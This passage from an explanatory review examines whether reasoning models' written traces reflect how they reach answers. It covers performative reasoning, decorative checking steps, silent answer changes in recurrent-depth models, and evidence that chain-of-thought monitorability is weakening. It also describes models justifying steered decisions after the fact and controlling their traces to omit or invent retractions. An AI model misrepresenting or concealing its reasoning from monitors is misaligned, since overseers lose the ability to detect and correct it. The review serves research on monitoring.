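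A model may be right to ignore a planted conclusion, because the steps before it still support the original answer. Xiong and colleagues accept this, and say they are measuring consistency, not correctness. Their results still mean that a model that withdraws A in favour of B at the end of its thinking may still answer A, so a reader has to check which answer it gives.

### Steps written after the answer is settled

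Researchers can avoid altering the text by looking for the answer in the model's activations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from the first part of its trace:

- a probe that reads the model's activations
- a prompt that makes the model answer immediately
- a second language model that reads only the text and reports whether it indicates an answer yet

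On MMLU questions, the first two methods were often right from the start of the trace, well before the text indicated an answer. The model kept writing as if it were still undecided, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. In one example, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave the eventual answer a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

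On GPQA questions, the three methods started much closer together. For R1, they also improved at almost the same rate, so the text seems to have reflected what the model had worked out at each point. A noticeable gap remained for GPT-OSS-120B.

The researchers then asked whether backtracking is performative too. From 522 R1 traces on MMLU, they picked out the 215 in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Backtracks, reconsiderations and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. Backtracks alone made up 0.1% and 0.3%, respectively.

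Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that these steps reflect real uncertainty. They write in their abstract that the steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the model's belief, but a twofold difference doesn't support so strong a claim. The confident traces also probably come more often from easy questions, where there is less to reconsider.

If a "wait" marks a change of mind, the probe should shift at about the same time. The two sometimes coincide, as on a question about Python where R1 first favoured the answer that is right in Python 2. At step 38 it wrote about how Python 3 differs, and the probe moved to a new answer at around the same point. But there was no consistent pattern across traces. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift as at other times, but this didn't hold on GPQA. In GPT-OSS-120B, the written reconsideration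 tended to come before the shift. The results also depended on the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count.

A model can also settle on an action before it writes. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe that could sometimes predict whether a model would call an external tool before the model had written any of its trace. When they steered the model towards the opposite decision, its behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new decision in its trace instead of resisting it.

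An early answer doesn't make the rest of the trace idle, however. The model may use the later steps to check the answer, and would have changed it if a check had failed. Zhao and colleagues designed a score that allows for this. They change the numbers in one step and measure how much the model's confidence in its final answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well:

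score = ½ × (size of the effect with earlier steps intact + size of the effect with earlier steps changed)

Suppose a step checks a result the model has already derived. With the earlier steps intact, changing the check lowers the model's confidence only from 0.95 to 0.93, so the check looks useless. With the earlier steps changed, the model's confidence is 0.70 if the check is correct and 0.10 if it isn't. The score averages these two differences, ½ × (0.02 + 0.60) = 0.31, which reflects that the check could have preserved the answer if the earlier steps had been wrong.

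Zhao and colleagues found that most steps scored very low. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the average on AIME problems was about 0.03, and only 2.3% of steps scored above 0.7. About 12% of the steps in which this model checked its own work scored below 0.005, compared with 21% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The researchers call such steps decorative. In one example, the model finds that a side of an octagon is about 4.14 inches, then writes "Wait" and recalculates the length to more decimal places. It gets 4.14 again, and the recalculation has almost no effect on its answer.

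The score probably understates how much some steps matter. Early in a hard problem, the model can't yet give the final answer whether or not a step is correct, so even an essential step may score close to zero. The method also works by changing the numbers in a step, and the addition experiments suggest that this change may itself make the model stop using the step.

The published examples also involve checking rather than retraction. The octagon calculation confirms what the model already had. In another example that Zhao and colleagues label backtracking, the model works out 20% of 50% of 80 by a second method and withdraws nothing. Their figures therefore show that some verification is decorative, but not how often a step that rejects an earlier one is decorative.

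### Should this text be called reasoning at all?

Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that a model's intermediate text shouldn't be read as its reasoning or described as thinking. Models write text that resembles human working because they learned from such text. Training then rewards the final answer, so nothing requires the steps to be valid, or to mean to the model what they mean to a reader. On this view, "aha" and "wait" are just tokens in a sequence that happens to help, and calling them thoughts encourages people to trust an answer more than they should.

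Members of the same group tested part of this in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that records the squares it considers, including those not on the final path. A program can check every line of such a trace. Models trained only on correct traces still often produced a correct path after an invalid trace. The researchers then paired each maze with the trace from a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched traces did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

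This is strong evidence that a trace can improve a model's answers without being a valid argument for them. It also shows that we can infer little about the steps in a trace from a correct answer.

The result may not carry over to large reasoning models. Cai and colleagues tried replacing relevant reasoning with reasoning from other questions, and Gandhi and colleagues tried replacing it with placeholder tokens. Neither substitute worked, so content mattered in those experiments. But they used pretrained language models, which already associate words with meanings, while the maze models were trained only on mazes.

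A second difficulty is that a training experiment doesn't show how a finished model uses its text. Relying on the content of mismatched traces would not have helped a model during training, but a model trained on relevant traces may well rely on them. In the addition experiment, a model did so whenever its written numbers agreed.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though they acknowledge that this will miss some cases. This is a more modest use of traces, because a trace can contain useful information without being a complete or accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Someone could therefore accept much of Kambhampati and colleagues' criticism and still want to read the traces.

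The two sides disagree about more than the word "reasoning", because they would expect different results from changing a step's meaning while keeping its style. The evidence so far is mixed and varies with the model and the difficulty of the task. The safest reading of a retraction is that "wait" by itself is weak evidence of anything, but a reader can check a stated reason, such as "2 appears twice", against the problem. If the reason is correct, the retraction is justified, whatever led the model to write it.

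### What readers never see

Many readers can't see the raw trace. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it hid the trace from users and showed them a summary written by a model. Roytburg and colleagues found that several newer services also return only summaries.

A summary can easily leave out discarded attempts. For the product-84 trace, the summary might be that the model factored 84, found {3, 4, 7} and proved that nothing smaller works. That would be a fair account of ending A, but for ending B it would leave out that the sum 2 + 2 + 3 + 7 first came up in an illegal proposal. So a reader can't conclude that the model never retracted anything just because the summary has no "wait" in it. When a summary does mention a change of mind, the reader is relying on a second piece of generated text to describe the first.

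The final explanation omits even more than the trace, since it is meant to present a finished argument. Xiong and colleagues found that it may also contain additional reasoning that conflicts with the trace.

Some revisions never appear as text. The model in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* passes its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any of the 30 passes and read the answer it would give at that point. When the model is told that starfish aren't fish and asked what they are, its leading answer is first "fish" and then "echinoderm". A user would see only the second answer.

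The model reversed itself like this in 32% of cases. It also took longer on harder choices, needing 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. (The paper's abstract describes this as a 54% reduction for the easier version, but 54% more passes for the harder version means about 35% fewer for the easier one.) When none of the options was correct, the model stayed undecided through all 30 passes.

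These results come from one 3.5-billion-parameter model and 260 multiple-choice questions, and a shift in probability from one option to another is much simpler than withdrawing a step in an argument. But the results show that a model can change its answer without writing anything. Ordinary reasoning models may do something similar. *Reasoning Theater* found no clear increase in written reconsideration near large changes in R1's confidence on GPQA questions, though a change in confidence isn't always a change of answer.

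### Will models keep writing their reasoning down?

Repeating the same layers in this way is called recurrent depth, and it may already be in wide use. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, uses it. Astra is also harder to monitor than earlier models. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety document for the model, praises most of what OpenAI says about monitorability but argues that the company seems to understate how much of it has been lost.

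OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) points to a more general trend. The researchers used two indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor through its trace: how well it solves problems without writing intermediate steps, and how far it can control what its trace contains.

Better reasoning without a visible trace went with lower perplexity, which means the base model predicts text better, and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI calls the measures of both abilities imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that its own tests of unreleased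 models also indicate that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Both measures are relevant to retractions. A model that can solve more of a problem internally may take and abandon more wrong steps before it writes anything. A model that can control its trace well could leave out a retraction, or write one that played no part in reaching the answer.
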